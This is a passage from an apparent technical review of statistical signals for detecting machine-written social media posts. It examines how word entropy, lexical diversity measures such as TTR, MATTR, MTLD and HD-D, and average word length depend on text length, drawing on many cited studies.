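
*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports a similar conflict in 200 human and machine texts. As usual, the machine text had lower average GPT-2 perplexity than the human text (30.2 versus 40.0). But the machine text was also less repetitive, since gzip compressed it only to 58.7% of its original size, compared with 54.1% for the human text. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose safe continuations while using a wider vocabulary than people do.

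This is weaker evidence about word entropy, because gzip also responds to repeated phrases and parts of words. It also compresses longer texts better, and the human texts may have been longer, since they average 62 verbs in the paper and the machine texts 50. Hadad and colleagues compared texts of nearly equal length and found the opposite, that machine text was more compressible than human text. But they also used different generating models, so length may not fully explain the difference.

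A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn whether higher or lower word entropy indicates machine-written text, so a reversal of the expected relationship does no harm on the platform where it was trained. The reversal can do harm if the classifier is used on a platform where posts are much longer or shorter.

### Why a few words give too low an estimate

H describes the 20 words in a post exactly, but on average it underestimates how varied the writer's word choice is in general.

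Entropy calculated from a small sample tends to be too low, as coin flips show. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If we flip it twice, half the time we get two heads or two tails, and the sample's entropy is 0. The other half of the time we get one of each, and it is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, half the true value. A sample can make the coin look more predictable than it is, but never less, so the errors don't cancel out.

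*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) gives the general proof that entropy calculated from a sample's word frequencies is, on average, below the true value. This happens because the frequencies are right on average, but entropy is a concave function of them (it curves downward).

The word entropy of a 20-word post can't exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, which is less than half of Montemurro and Zanette's figure of 9.1 bits for the word frequencies of whole English texts. Even a text with no repeated words would need about 550 words to reach 9.1 bits.

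#### The Miller–Madow correction

The oldest remedy is to add an estimate of the missing amount. If *K* is the number of words the writer could have used, the Miller–Madow correction is:

corrected H = H + (*K* − 1)/(2*N*)

Arora and colleagues derive the average shortfall as follows. It equals the average divergence between the sample frequencies and the true probabilities. For large samples this divergence is approximately the sum, over all possible words, of (sample frequency − *p*)²/(2*p*), where *p* is now the true probability. The average squared error of a sample frequency is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, so each word contributes (1 − *p*)/(2*N*). The probabilities of the *K* words add up to 1, so the total is (*K* − 1)/(2*N*).

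The correction is in nats and must be multiplied by 1.44 before it is added to an entropy in bits. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) prints the unconverted correction beside an entropy in bits, so the correction is about 31% too small.

On a 20-word post, the correction fails whichever value of *K* we choose. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it adds 361 bits (250 nats), although the entropy of such a vocabulary can't exceed 13.3 bits. The approximation only works when the sample is much larger than the vocabulary.

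In practice *K* is unknown, and *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the usual substitute, the number of distinct words in the sample. For a 20-word post without repeats, the correction then adds 19/40 nats, or 0.69 bits, and gives 5.01 bits. That is still about 4 bits below the figure for English but above 4.32 bits, the maximum for a vocabulary of 20 words. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* warns that the correction can overshoot the maximum.

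The correction does not remove the effect of length either. It raises the drivers reply from 3.58 to 4.25 bits and the council reply from 4.22 to 4.79, so the council reply, which is longer, still scores higher.

#### Better estimators

Statisticians have developed many better corrections. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) recommends two that allow for words the sample has missed, the Chao–Shen estimator and a later one by Chao, Wang and Jost. Arora and colleagues compared six estimators on word frequencies from five languages. With 100 words, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator was the most accurate in four of the languages. But 100 words was their smallest sample of real word frequencies, and it is five times the length of a 20-word post.

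The Chao–Shen estimator, for example, can fail on shorter texts. It uses the share of words that occur only once to estimate how much of the vocabulary is missing from the sample. If every word occurs only once, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula returns an entropy of 0. To avoid this, Arora and colleagues reduce the count of words that occur once by one.

With that fix, every 20-word post without repeats gets 8.85 bits, which is close to 9.1, and every 12-word post without repeats gets 7.45. If the 20-word post uses one word twice, even "the", its estimate drops to 7.58 bits.

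No estimator that uses only word counts can solve this problem. If no word repeats, the counts are a list of *N* ones, which gives no information except the text's length.

#### Dividing by log *N*

Another approach is to divide H by its maximum, log *N*. Every text without repeated words then scores 1, whatever its length. In the table, this ranks the drivers reply above the council reply, as the type-token ratio does.

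This removes the automatic advantage of longer posts, but scores will differ little, and many posts will have identical ones. A 20-word post scores 1 with no repeats, 0.98 with one word used twice and 0.95 with two words used twice.

The result still depends on length, but now it falls as texts get longer, because longer texts repeat more of their words. Koplenig and colleagues report a word entropy of 12.28 bits for the whole *Der Spiegel* archive. Dividing by log₂ *N* gives 0.44, which is lower than a 12-word reply would usually score, even though the magazine's vocabulary is no less varied. The next section covers diversity measures that correct for length more carefully.

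### When word entropy is useful

Word entropy takes about as little computation as counting words and, unlike perplexity, doesn't require choosing a language model to measure it. It can also be informative on long texts of equal length.

In *The rising entropy of English in the attention economy*, Pilgrim, Guo and Hills (2024) cut all their samples to 2,000 words, because word entropy depends on length, and discarded texts that were too short. In 22,233 samples of American English, they found that word entropy had risen since about 1900. It was higher in news and magazines than in longer formats, and higher still in social media feeds.

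For social media, they joined posts in chronological order until they had 2,000 words, because they thought lexical measures of short samples "have little meaning". They point out that joining posts raises the entropy, since the subject keeps changing. The resulting figure describes a feed and can't be used to judge any one post in it.

Koplenig and colleagues show that comparisons can mislead when sample lengths differ. They compared word entropy with the Zipf exponent, which measures how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. The two had a correlation of 0.99 across samples of all sizes, but a median correlation of −0.92 among samples of the same size. Both measures rise with sample size, which had hidden the negative relationship between them.

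Word entropy may not distinguish human from machine text even when the texts are of equal length, which makes the comparison fair. Hadad and colleagues compared human continuations of a text with continuations by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, keeping only those of 466 to 489 words. Average word entropy was broadly similar for the two groups, while the compression ratio differed more. Texts of that length contain plenty of repetition to measure, so this is fairly good evidence that word entropy alone is a weak detector for those models.

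Word entropy may do better at finding repetition across posts. Suppose ten accounts post the same 12-word reply, and no word occurs twice in it. Each post has an entropy of 3.58 bits, the maximum for its length. The ten posts combined also have an entropy of 3.58 bits, because each word still makes up the same share of the text. If the ten replies used 120 different words instead, their combined entropy would be 6.91 bits. Low combined entropy can therefore reveal a templated campaign, although people copying a slogan would produce the same result.

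For single posts, any information beyond length is in the second term of the formula, (1/*N*) Σ *n* log *n*, which equals log *N* − H. This term is zero when no word repeats and grows with repetition. To test whether word entropy adds anything to word count, a researcher can train one classifier on word count alone and another on word count plus this term, then compare their accuracy on new posts. If the second is no more accurate, word entropy was only measuring length.

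## Lexical diversity and its dependence on text length

The type-token ratio (TTR), or distinct words divided by total words, is the simplest measure of lexical diversity. It is 1 for a text that never repeats a word and falls as more of the words are repeats.

Studies differ in what they count as a distinct word. Some count "cut", "cuts" and "cutting" as three words, while others reduce them to one dictionary form, which lowers TTR. A more serious problem is that TTR falls as a text gets longer, even if the writer's vocabulary stays just as varied.

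### Why TTR falls

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. It starts at 1 because the first word is always new. Each later word adds to the total, but adds to the number of distinct words only if it hasn't appeared before. Common words such as "the" and "to" soon repeat, as do words related to the topic, so new words become rarer and the TTR tends to fall as the text gets longer.

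Heaps' law is an approximate formula for this slowdown. In a text of *N* words, the number of distinct words *V* is:

V = α · N^β

The constants α and β are fitted to the texts, and β is less than 1. Dividing both sides by *N* gives the type-token ratio:

TTR = α · N^(β − 1)

Because β − 1 is negative, TTR falls as *N* grows. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that this formula closely matched their collections of more than a billion words. Here is what it gives for a writer with α = 1.7 and β = 0.8 (invented but reasonable values):

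| Words | Distinct words | TTR | Root TTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.93 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 68 | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 245 | 0.49 | 11.0 |

With a threshold of 0.6, this writer would fall on one side in a 100-word comment and on the other in a 500-word one.

Heaps' law describes long texts and can't be used to correct the TTR of very short posts. With these constants, it predicts that any text shorter than about 14 words has more distinct words than total words, which is impossible.

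Root TTR, in the last column, is an old attempt to correct for length by dividing the number of distinct words by the square root of *N*. It overcorrects, so longer texts score higher. *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices* (Kyle, Sung and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects in interviews with Japanese learners of English. Across samples of 50 to 400 words, the correlation with length was −0.87 for TTR and +0.82 for Root TTR.

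### Three better corrections

#### Moving-average TTR (MATTR)

MATTR computes the TTR of words 1 to 50, then of words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the text, and averages the results. Because every window has the same length, a long text does not automatically score lower than a short one.

The human "lol" reply about the bus route is too short for a 50-word window, so this example uses a window of ten words. The reply has 14 words, which gives five windows. Four of them contain one repeated word and have a TTR of 0.9, and the other has no repeats, so the average is 0.92. The machine reply has 15 windows, four of which contain "the" twice, and its average is 0.97. With a window of five words, both replies would score 1, because neither repeats a word within five consecutive words.

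#### MTLD

The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words it takes for the TTR to fall to 0.72. The steps are:

1. Read from the start of the text, updating the TTR after each word. When it drops below 0.72, close the segment and start a new one. Segments must have at least ten words.
2. Count the unfinished segment at the end as a fraction. If its TTR is 0.86, halfway between 1 and 0.72, it counts as half a segment.
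3. Divide the number of words by the number of segments.
4. Repeat from the end of the text to the beginning, and average the two results.

Suppose the forward pass divides a 100-word comment into segments of 40 and 35 words, leaving 25 words with a TTR of 0.86. Those 25 words count as half a segment, so the comment has 2.5 segments, or 40 words per segment. If the backward pass gives exactly two segments, its result is 50, and the MTLD is the average of the two results, 45.

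A short post usually ends before its TTR reaches 0.72, so the whole score comes from the fraction in step 2. The formula then reduces to 0.28*N*²/*r*, where *r* is the number of repeats (total words minus distinct words). The machine reply has 24 words and one repeat, which gives an MTLD of 161. Changing "this route" to "the route" adds a second repeat and cuts the score to 81. A post with no repeats has no MTLD, because the formula would divide by zero.

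#### HD-D

HD-D is the TTR we would expect in a random sample of 42 words from the text. The name refers to the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that a sample drawn without replacement includes a particular word. If a word occurs *n* times in a text of *N* words, that probability is:

P = 1 − C(N − n, 42) / C(N, 42)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up P for all the distinct words in the text gives the expected number of distinct words in the sample, and dividing that number by 42 gives HD-D.

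Suppose a 100-word text has 50 words that occur once, ten that occur twice and six that occur five times. The probability that a given word appears in a random sample of 42 words from the text is 0.42 if it occurs once, 0.67 if it occurs twice and 0.94 if it occurs five times. The sample is therefore expected to contain about 33.3 distinct words, and dividing by 42 gives an HD-D of 0.79. The TTR of the whole text is 0.66.

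HD-D ignores word order, while MATTR and MTLD process the words in sequence. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (Bestgen, 2024), a review of these measures, gives the example of an essay whose conclusion repeats its introduction. HD-D reflects that repetition, but MATTR does not, because no window covers both passages.

### How long a text has to be

| Measure | Shortest text it can score | Stable in tests from |
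|---|---|---|
| TTR | 1 word | never |
| MATTR, 50-word window | 50 words | 50 words |
| MTLD | about 10 words, with a repeat | 50 to 100 words |
| HD-D | 42 words | 60 or 190 words |

The evidence for stability across text lengths is most consistent for MATTR. Kyle and colleagues found almost no correlation between MATTR and text length from 50 to 400 words. They also cite an earlier test by Zenker and Kyle on 4,542 learner essays, in which MATTR was the most stable of nine measures between 50 and 200 words.

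MTLD also did well. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, found it was the only measure in their comparison that did not vary with length. Kyle and colleagues found it stable from 50 words, but a smaller study they cite found that it became stable only at 100 words. *PSI-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of simulated patients, follows the measurement literature in using MTLD only on conversations with at least 100 words from the patient.

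Researchers disagree about how much HD-D depends on text length. Kyle and colleagues cut each interview into consecutive pieces and found a correlation of 0.51 between HD-D and the length of the piece. Within narrower ranges of length, HD-D became reliable only from about 190 words. Bestgen considers this an unfair test, because cutting a text into pieces changes which other words each word appears with. He instead kept one word out of every two, three or four, so that even the short samples covered the whole text. HD-D barely changed as the samples shrank to 60 words.

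The result from consecutive pieces is probably more relevant to social media, because a 60-word post is a passage about one subject, unlike a 240-word essay with three-quarters of its words deleted.

None of these tests used texts shorter than 50 words, and most posts are much shorter. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) includes 120,000 tweets and 250,000 Discord messages among its human references, and both sets average about 14 words per message. The tweets date from when the limit was 140 characters, but even 280 characters hold only about 50 words, enough for a single MATTR window. Reddit comments can be longer, but fewer than a quarter of those collected by La Cava and colleagues reached 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

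A shorter window would make MATTR usable on more posts. Kyle and colleagues also tried an 11-word window, which predicted the learners' speaking scores better than the 50-word one. But a 15-word post has only five such windows, and they share most of their words, so one repeated word can affect all of them.

Changing the window also changes what a measure captures, because a short window registers only words repeated close together. Bestgen recalculated MATTR, MTLD, HD-D and similar measures with ten different settings each. Even for the best measures, agreement between settings barely exceeded 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. A study can therefore rank two texts differently depending on a setting that most researchers leave at its default.

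### Is machine text more or less diverse?

Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, reviewed 44 studies and concluded that nearly all the relevant ones report lower lexical diversity in machine text. They name seven such studies and two exceptions, Zindela (2023) and Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025). Zindela found higher diversity overall in machine text but lower diversity in function words, such as prepositions and pronouns.

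The survey's summary groups different diversity measures together, so it mixes results that may depend on text length with results that don't. It also mostly reflects one model and one language, because 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5 and 40 used English. Only nine studies tried more than one prompt.

The clearest result in the other direction comes from Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*. They asked people and models to write at least 250 words on the same English exam question, whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects or to specialize in one. They recruited the 240 human writers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Half were native speakers of English, and each half was divided equally among four levels of education, from high school to a doctorate. Four ChatGPT models wrote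 30 essays each.

The machine essays had higher MATTR, averaging 42.99 distinct words per 50-word window (a ratio of 0.86) compared with 38.49 (0.77) in the human essays. The standard deviations were below 2, which implies an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores in each group are normally distributed.

Kendro and colleagues measured five other aspects of diversity, and all five differed significantly:

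- The machine essays were longer, with 466 words on average against 273.
- They had more distinct words, 249 against 131.
- They spread their words slightly more evenly, with an evenness score of 0.98 against 0.97.
- They had slightly more words that shared a meaning with another word, with a score of 1.04 against 1.03.
- They repeated words at close range much less often. The score for repeats within 20 words was 6.9, compared with 16.4 for people.

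A classifier that used MATTR and the last three of these measures, leaving out the two that depend directly on length, correctly classified 70 of 72 test essays. The repeats within 20 words contributed most to its decisions. This is strong evidence that such a classifier works on essays of several hundred words on one question, but not that it would work on posts.

### What length explains

The same essays show how a study could reach the opposite conclusion. This table gives the averages for each group, with TTR calculated from the average numbers of words and distinct words:

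| Writer | Words | Distinct words | TTR | Distinct words per 50 (MATTR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 |

GPT-3.5's essays are slightly less diverse than human essays when measured by TTR, and GPT-4's are about as diverse, but both models' essays are clearly more diverse than human ones when measured by MATTR. Both comparisons use the same essays, so the reversal comes entirely from the measure. Most of the surveyed studies also used GPT-3.5, so uncorrected text length could explain some of their findings of low diversity. The number of findings affected depends on which studies used plain TTR on texts of unequal length.

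The Hindi benchmark in *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) is an extreme case. It compares human news, encyclopedia articles, answers and essays with text from eight models. The human texts averaged 29 words, with 23 distinct words and a TTR of 0.84. The models' averages ranged from 115 to 773 words, with 48 to 133 distinct words and TTRs between 0.40 and 0.60. Every model therefore used more distinct words than people did but had a lower TTR.

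Agrahari and colleagues interpret the lower ratios as more repetition relative to vocabulary size. That is arithmetically correct, but much longer texts would repeat more words whoever wrote them. The human texts averaged 171 characters. The benchmark widened the difference in length by setting a minimum of about 1,000 characters for machine texts, although five of the eight models averaged less than that.

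Heaps' law gives a rough estimate of how much TTR falls with length. If β is 0.8, human text with a TTR of 0.84 at 29 words would have a TTR of about 0.63 at 127 words, the average length for GPT-3.5. If β is 0.7, it would have about 0.54. GPT-3.5's TTR was 0.60, between the two estimates, so these figures can't show whether it was more or less diverse than people. Gemma's TTR of 0.40 at 136 words is below both estimates, so its text may be repetitive even after allowing for length.

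Length can't explain every finding of lower diversity, though. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* compares collections of 8 million words each and finds 122,758 distinct words in the human collection and 46,260 in the machine one. It also compares a memoir generated by ChatGPT with an excerpt of about the same length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an early twentieth-century autobiography. The excerpt has 4,666 distinct words and the ChatGPT memoir has 2,316.

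These results may differ because diversity within a text is distinct from diversity across texts. A model can avoid repeating words within each essay and still use the same vocabulary in essay after essay. Pooling thousands of texts exposes this repetition, but calculating MATTR separately for each essay does not.

In *SlopBench*, Mistral Large was in the middle of the 18 models by MTLD, but when given the same task ten times, it began with its most common five-word opening about 92% of the time on average. Removing email greetings and any headings barely changed this result. A set of machine-written replies on a platform could therefore look repetitive even if each reply has a high TTR.

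### Which people and which models

In the essay study, the eight human groups all averaged between 38.3 and 38.7 distinct words per window, so neither education nor native language changed how people compared with the models. But all the participants answered an undemanding question for a flat fee. Kendro and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have hurried, and that more time spent writing may go with higher diversity. Professional writers could well score higher.

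Roongta and colleagues compared 18 recent models with human writing from old Enron emails, blog posts, tweets and Discord messages. Every model had a higher MTLD than the human average in all four genres. This result means little for tweets and chat, because most of the human messages were too short to score. The email comparison is better, since the human emails had a median length of 90 words and the models were typically asked for at most 110. The human emails had an average MTLD of 101.5, while the models ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5). However, the human emails were not written for the same tasks, so differences in subject could explain a gap as small as GPT-5.4 Mini's.

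Results differ when the human writers are professional journalists. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines. Paragraphs by models from 2023 were the most diverse, while those by newer models were less diverse than the journalists'. Each sample had at least 24,000 sentences, so sample size is unlikely to explain the result.

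Gude and colleagues measured the variety of grammatical word classes, such as proper nouns or verbs that take an object, so a text can use many different adjectives and nouns and still score low. The newer models wrote fewer names, dates and quantities than the journalists, which would reduce the variety of classes even with a rich vocabulary. The result concerns a different kind of diversity from MATTR, so it doesn't contradict the higher MATTR in machine essays.

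The two studies also seem to disagree about whether diversity rises or falls in newer models. In the essays, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar MATTR, GPT-4.5 was higher and o4-mini was highest. In the news paragraphs, newer models were less diverse than older ones. However, the news study compared older base models, which simply continue a text, with newer models trained to follow instructions. The essay study does not include this change in training, because all four of its models were chat models.

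Differences between model generations probably explain part of the disagreement among studies of chatbots. Kendro and colleagues note that earlier research often found text from older ChatGPT models less diverse than human text, and text from newer models more diverse. Wen and Laporte, for example, found that marketing stories by GPT-3.5 were less diverse than human ones, while those by GPT-4 were more diverse. But model generation can't explain all of the disagreement, because even GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on MATTR in the essay study.

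### Comparing posts at equal length

Treffers-Daller (2013), in *Measuring lexical diversity among L2 learners of French*, found that even the corrected measures depended on the length of the text segments, and concluded that it is safest to compare texts of the same length. For posts, that could mean keeping the first 12 words of each and discarding shorter posts. Plain TTR is then a fair measure, because *N* is the same for every post.

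The drawback of this cut is that it leaves so few possible TTR values that many human and machine posts will have exactly the same score. Among the four example replies, the machine reply and "Nobody asked drivers…" both have a TTR of 1 after the cut, while the "lol" reply and "The council cut…" each have one repeated word and a TTR of 0.92. Averages over thousands of posts could still reveal a difference, but a single post gives very little evidence.

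Another option is to join posts from the same account until there are enough words for MATTR. Windows that span more than one post will often mix topics, which raises diversity. An account that comments on many topics could then look more like a machine than one that keeps returning to the same topic.

A classifier can also use both TTR and word count. Their product is the number of distinct words, and a flexible classifier can learn what TTR is normal for a post of each length. TTR may then be useful even though it is misleading alone. A high importance score for TTR still wouldn't prove that machines and people differ in vocabulary, since the classifier may be using TTR partly as a substitute for length.

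## Word count and average word length

Machine replies are often longer than human ones. People usually reply to someone who has read the same thread, so "lol same" can be a complete reply. A chatbot is more likely to write full sentences with a reason and perhaps a suggestion. Companies train chat models on complete example answers and on ratings from people, who tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers.

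In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers. Human reviews averaged 155 words, while the models' averages ranged from 194 words for Llama 3.3 70B to 516 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Baidya and colleagues warn that when lengths differ this much, a classifier can be highly accurate just by learning to tell texts apart by length.

### How easily the length signal disappears

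In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked three models to write tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The machine tweets averaged 15 to 19 tokens, compared with 18 for Trump's real tweets and 15 for Obama's. The prompt gave no word limit, so the word "tweet" was apparently enough to produce a realistic length. A platform's character limit also narrows the gap in length between human and machine text, because it prevents the long replies that would make machine text easy to identify.

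Machine-written text can be longer or shorter than human text. In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025), children's picture stories averaged 111 tokens, while machine stories averaged 189 when the prompt contained no examples and 83 when it included some. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), human research abstracts averaged 189 tokens, machine-written ones 175 and machine rewrites 143. The prompts set a token limit, but the machine abstracts were well below it, so the limit doesn't explain the difference.

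A detector can learn to treat short texts as machine-written if the machine texts in its training data are more often short than the human ones. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained a neural classifier on Kazakh text in which 18.5% of machine passages and 0.5% of human ones had fewer than 120 words. At its default threshold, the classifier flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages as machine-written and 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. Short texts are harder to classify, so this increase alone doesn't prove that the classifier had learned to use length. But when Ozaman added training text from two more models, one of which usually wrote fewer than 120 words, the share of 50-word human excerpts flagged rose to 82.2%.

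### Measures of lexical sophistication

Lexical sophistication is how long, rare or advanced a text's words are. Average word length is the easiest measure to compute, and it works as a rough substitute for the others because rare words tend to be longer.

One way to measure how common a text's words are is to calculate the share that fall outside, say, the 5,000 most common words on a frequency list. The result depends on which texts the list was built from, since "lol" is rare in books but common in posts.

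Another option is to average the frequencies of all the words, but very common words dominate this average. "The" makes up about 5% of English text, so using it one less time per hundred words lowers the average by about 0.0005, which is nearly as large as the difference between human and machine text in the next table. Averaging the logarithms of the frequencies gives rare words more influence.

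Age-of-acquisition norms list the ages at which people say they learned particular words. A text's score is the average age for its words. "Use" and "utilize" mean nearly the same thing, but children learn "use" years earlier.

All these measures are easily distorted in short posts. Suppose a chatbot replies to the bus story, "Many residents depend on this service, so the council should reconsider." A person replies, "tbh the bus was always late anyway, ppl will just drive." Here is the average word length of the machine reply and of four versions of the human one:

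| Reply | Words | Letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 11 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Human, with "to be honest" and "people" spelled out | 13 | 54 | 4.2 |
| Human, as written | 11 | 44 | 4.0 |
| Human, plus #SaveOurBuses | 12 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Human, plus #SaveOurBuses and @citycouncilnews | 13 | 71 | 5.5 |

The abbreviations make little difference, but one hashtag and one mention eliminate the gap. A link would distort the average even more. Frequency lists and age-of-acquisition norms usually lack tags, usernames and much slang, so scores based on them depend on how the program handles missing words.

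### How large the difference is

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles. The rewrites averaged 496 words, slightly fewer than the originals' 511. In the table below, *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and the AUROC is the value that *d* implies if scores are normally distributed.

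| Measure | Human | Machine | Size of *d* | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 4.95 | 5.25 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | 103 | 135 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Average surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Average word frequency | 0.0073 | 0.0067 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

Word length separates these texts better than surprisal, which requires a language model. However, surprisal was computed with a small model, OPT-125M, and a stronger detector such as Binoculars might have done better. The prompt used to generate the machine-written texts may also have exaggerated the differences in vocabulary. It required the generating model to use its own wording, so if the journalist had already used the plainest word, the replacement was likely to be longer or rarer.

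The same difference of 0.3 letters would be much less useful in a short post. If individual word lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5 letters (an assumed but realistic figure), the AUROC would be only about 0.63 on 15-word posts.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models with people in conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. Every model used longer words than people in all five. In the peer-review study, words averaged 5.80 letters for people and up to 6.61 for the models.

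Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from research papers. GPT-3.5's versions used longer words and words with a higher age of acquisition, meaning that people typically learn them later. Age of acquisition was the most important of the 24 features in their statistical model. In about 37,000 real papers, they found a similar shift after ChatGPT's release, including more "utilize" and less "use". But the same features distinguished paragraphs from before and after the release with an AUROC of only 0.65. This is unsurprising, because many of the later paragraphs presumably had no machine editing.

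Long words are also a sign of formal writing by people. In Alsadhan's data, all three models used longer words than Trump, but their imitations of Obama differed little in word length from his own tweets. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), average word length was among the strongest features for distinguishing student reports, machine reports and expert writing. A detector that relies on word length will tend to flag people who write formally.

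### Why instruction tuning may lengthen words

Some evidence suggests that instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, makes its writing more formal. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a study by Reinhart and colleagues in which tuned models used nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. Nominalizations are nouns formed from other words, such as "implementation" from "implement", and are usually longer than the originals. Base versions of Llama imitated human text better than the tuned versions. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) also reports that base models generally match human style better.

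One possible reason is that the example answers used for tuning are mostly careful explanatory prose, so the model keeps that style even in casual conversation. Another is that raters reward polished writing. Miletić and Falk suggest that models may have learned to prefer words such as "enhance" and "highlight" from human feedback. In their study, 20 language-technology researchers compared original passages with GPT-3.5's improved versions and tended to find the improved versions clearer and more exciting, though the effects were modest (*d* of 0.38 and 0.26). If the people who rate training answers have similar tastes, tuning would reinforce this style. But the passages differed in many ways besides word length, so the ratings don't show that readers like long words.

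### Length as a clue and as a condition for measurement

A post's length can be evidence about who wrote it, and it also determines how reliable the other evidence is.

A classifier trained on long machine posts and short human ones will treat length as evidence of machine writing, even in a careful 300-word comment by a person. Longer posts also give more stable estimates of perplexity and word length. The classifier may therefore be more confident about a long post because these estimates are more stable, because the training data linked length to machine writing, or both. Studies that analyze only long posts to get reliable estimates may be selecting the posts most likely to be machine-written.

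Janga and Zhan give a formula for how much text a detector needs. To catch 80% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, it is:

tokens needed = current length × ((1.64 × human SD + 0.84 × machine SD) / difference between averages)²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores at the current length. For GPT-2 log-likelihood at 200 tokens, the standard deviations are 0.42 and 0.46 and the averages differ by 0.46. The squared term is about 5.5, so the detector would need about 1,100 tokens. This assumes that the averages differ by the same amount in longer texts, which Janga and Zhan did not test.

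They also propose that a detector return no result at lengths where it would miss too much machine text. When they required detectors to catch 80% of machine text, none of their three met the requirement at any length up to 200 tokens. Only Binoculars met a 50% requirement, and only at 200 tokens. So if a detector doesn't flag a 15-word reply, that is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

### Length effects that look like differences in style

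If human and machine texts differ in length, a study can mistake the effect of length for a difference in writing. These perplexities come from Janga and Zhan's average GPT-2 log-probabilities:

| | 10 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 240 | 32 |
| Machine text | 211 | 20 |

Comparing ten-token human replies with 200-token machine replies would give perplexities of 240 and 20, a twelvefold difference. When the lengths are equal, human perplexity is 1.1 times machine perplexity at ten tokens and 1.6 times at 200. On a logarithmic scale, length seems to account for about four-fifths of the twelvefold difference. Some of this apparent length effect may come from a change in sources, because news made up a third of the human passages at ten tokens but only 2.5% at 200. Comparing short machine replies with long human ones would reverse the result, making the machine text look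 less predictable.

The type-token ratio (TTR) has the same problem because it falls as texts get longer. In the peer-review study, Li and colleagues report a TTR of 0.73 for human reviews and 0.57 to 0.70 for machine reviews, and conclude that the models' vocabulary is less diverse, but the machine reviews were also longer. By Heaps' law with β = 0.8, the human reviews would have a TTR of about 0.70 at 194 words and 0.57 at 516. GPT-5-mini's TTR was 0.70, and every model averaged at least 194 words, so its vocabulary was probably at least as diverse as that of human reviews of equal length. Llama 3.3 70B had a TTR of 0.57 at only 194 words, so its reviews do seem more repetitive.

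*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Machine-written research papers were shorter than human ones and had a higher share of distinct words, at 0.43 against 0.26. Length probably explains part of the difference in distinct words here too.

Length doesn't explain every difference in lexical diversity. The machine-written picture stories had a less varied vocabulary than the children's stories, whether they were longer or shorter. If length were the only cause, the shorter machine stories should have scored higher.

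### Controlling for length

Baidya and colleagues matched the lengths of human and machine texts to within 20% before comparing them. This kept about 99% of one dataset and 95% of the other, but it leaves a small bias if the machine text is usually longer. Under Heaps' law with β = 0.8, a text 20% longer has a type-token ratio about 4% lower. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) avoids this bias by trimming the longer text in each pair to the token count of the shorter one.

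A fixed window uses the same length for the whole study. Nieth and colleagues cut every text at the first sentence end after 400 tokens, with a maximum of 440, so verbosity can't explain why the models used longer words. However, a 400-token window would exclude nearly every post on most social platforms.

A third method keeps all the texts and includes length as a covariate, meaning an extra variable in the statistical model:

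log-odds that a machine wrote the text = *a* + *b* × log(word count) + *c* × measure

The coefficient *c* shows how much the measure adds among texts of the same length. This works only if human and machine posts overlap in length. If every human post has fewer than 20 words and every machine post more than 50, there are no human and machine posts of equal length to compare. Researchers can also compare texts within length groups. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) does this and finds that human and machine texts remain partly separated in the short, medium and long groups.

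These controls deliberately remove length as a clue. They are right for a study of style, but they can make a detector seem less effective than it would be on a platform where machine posts are longer.

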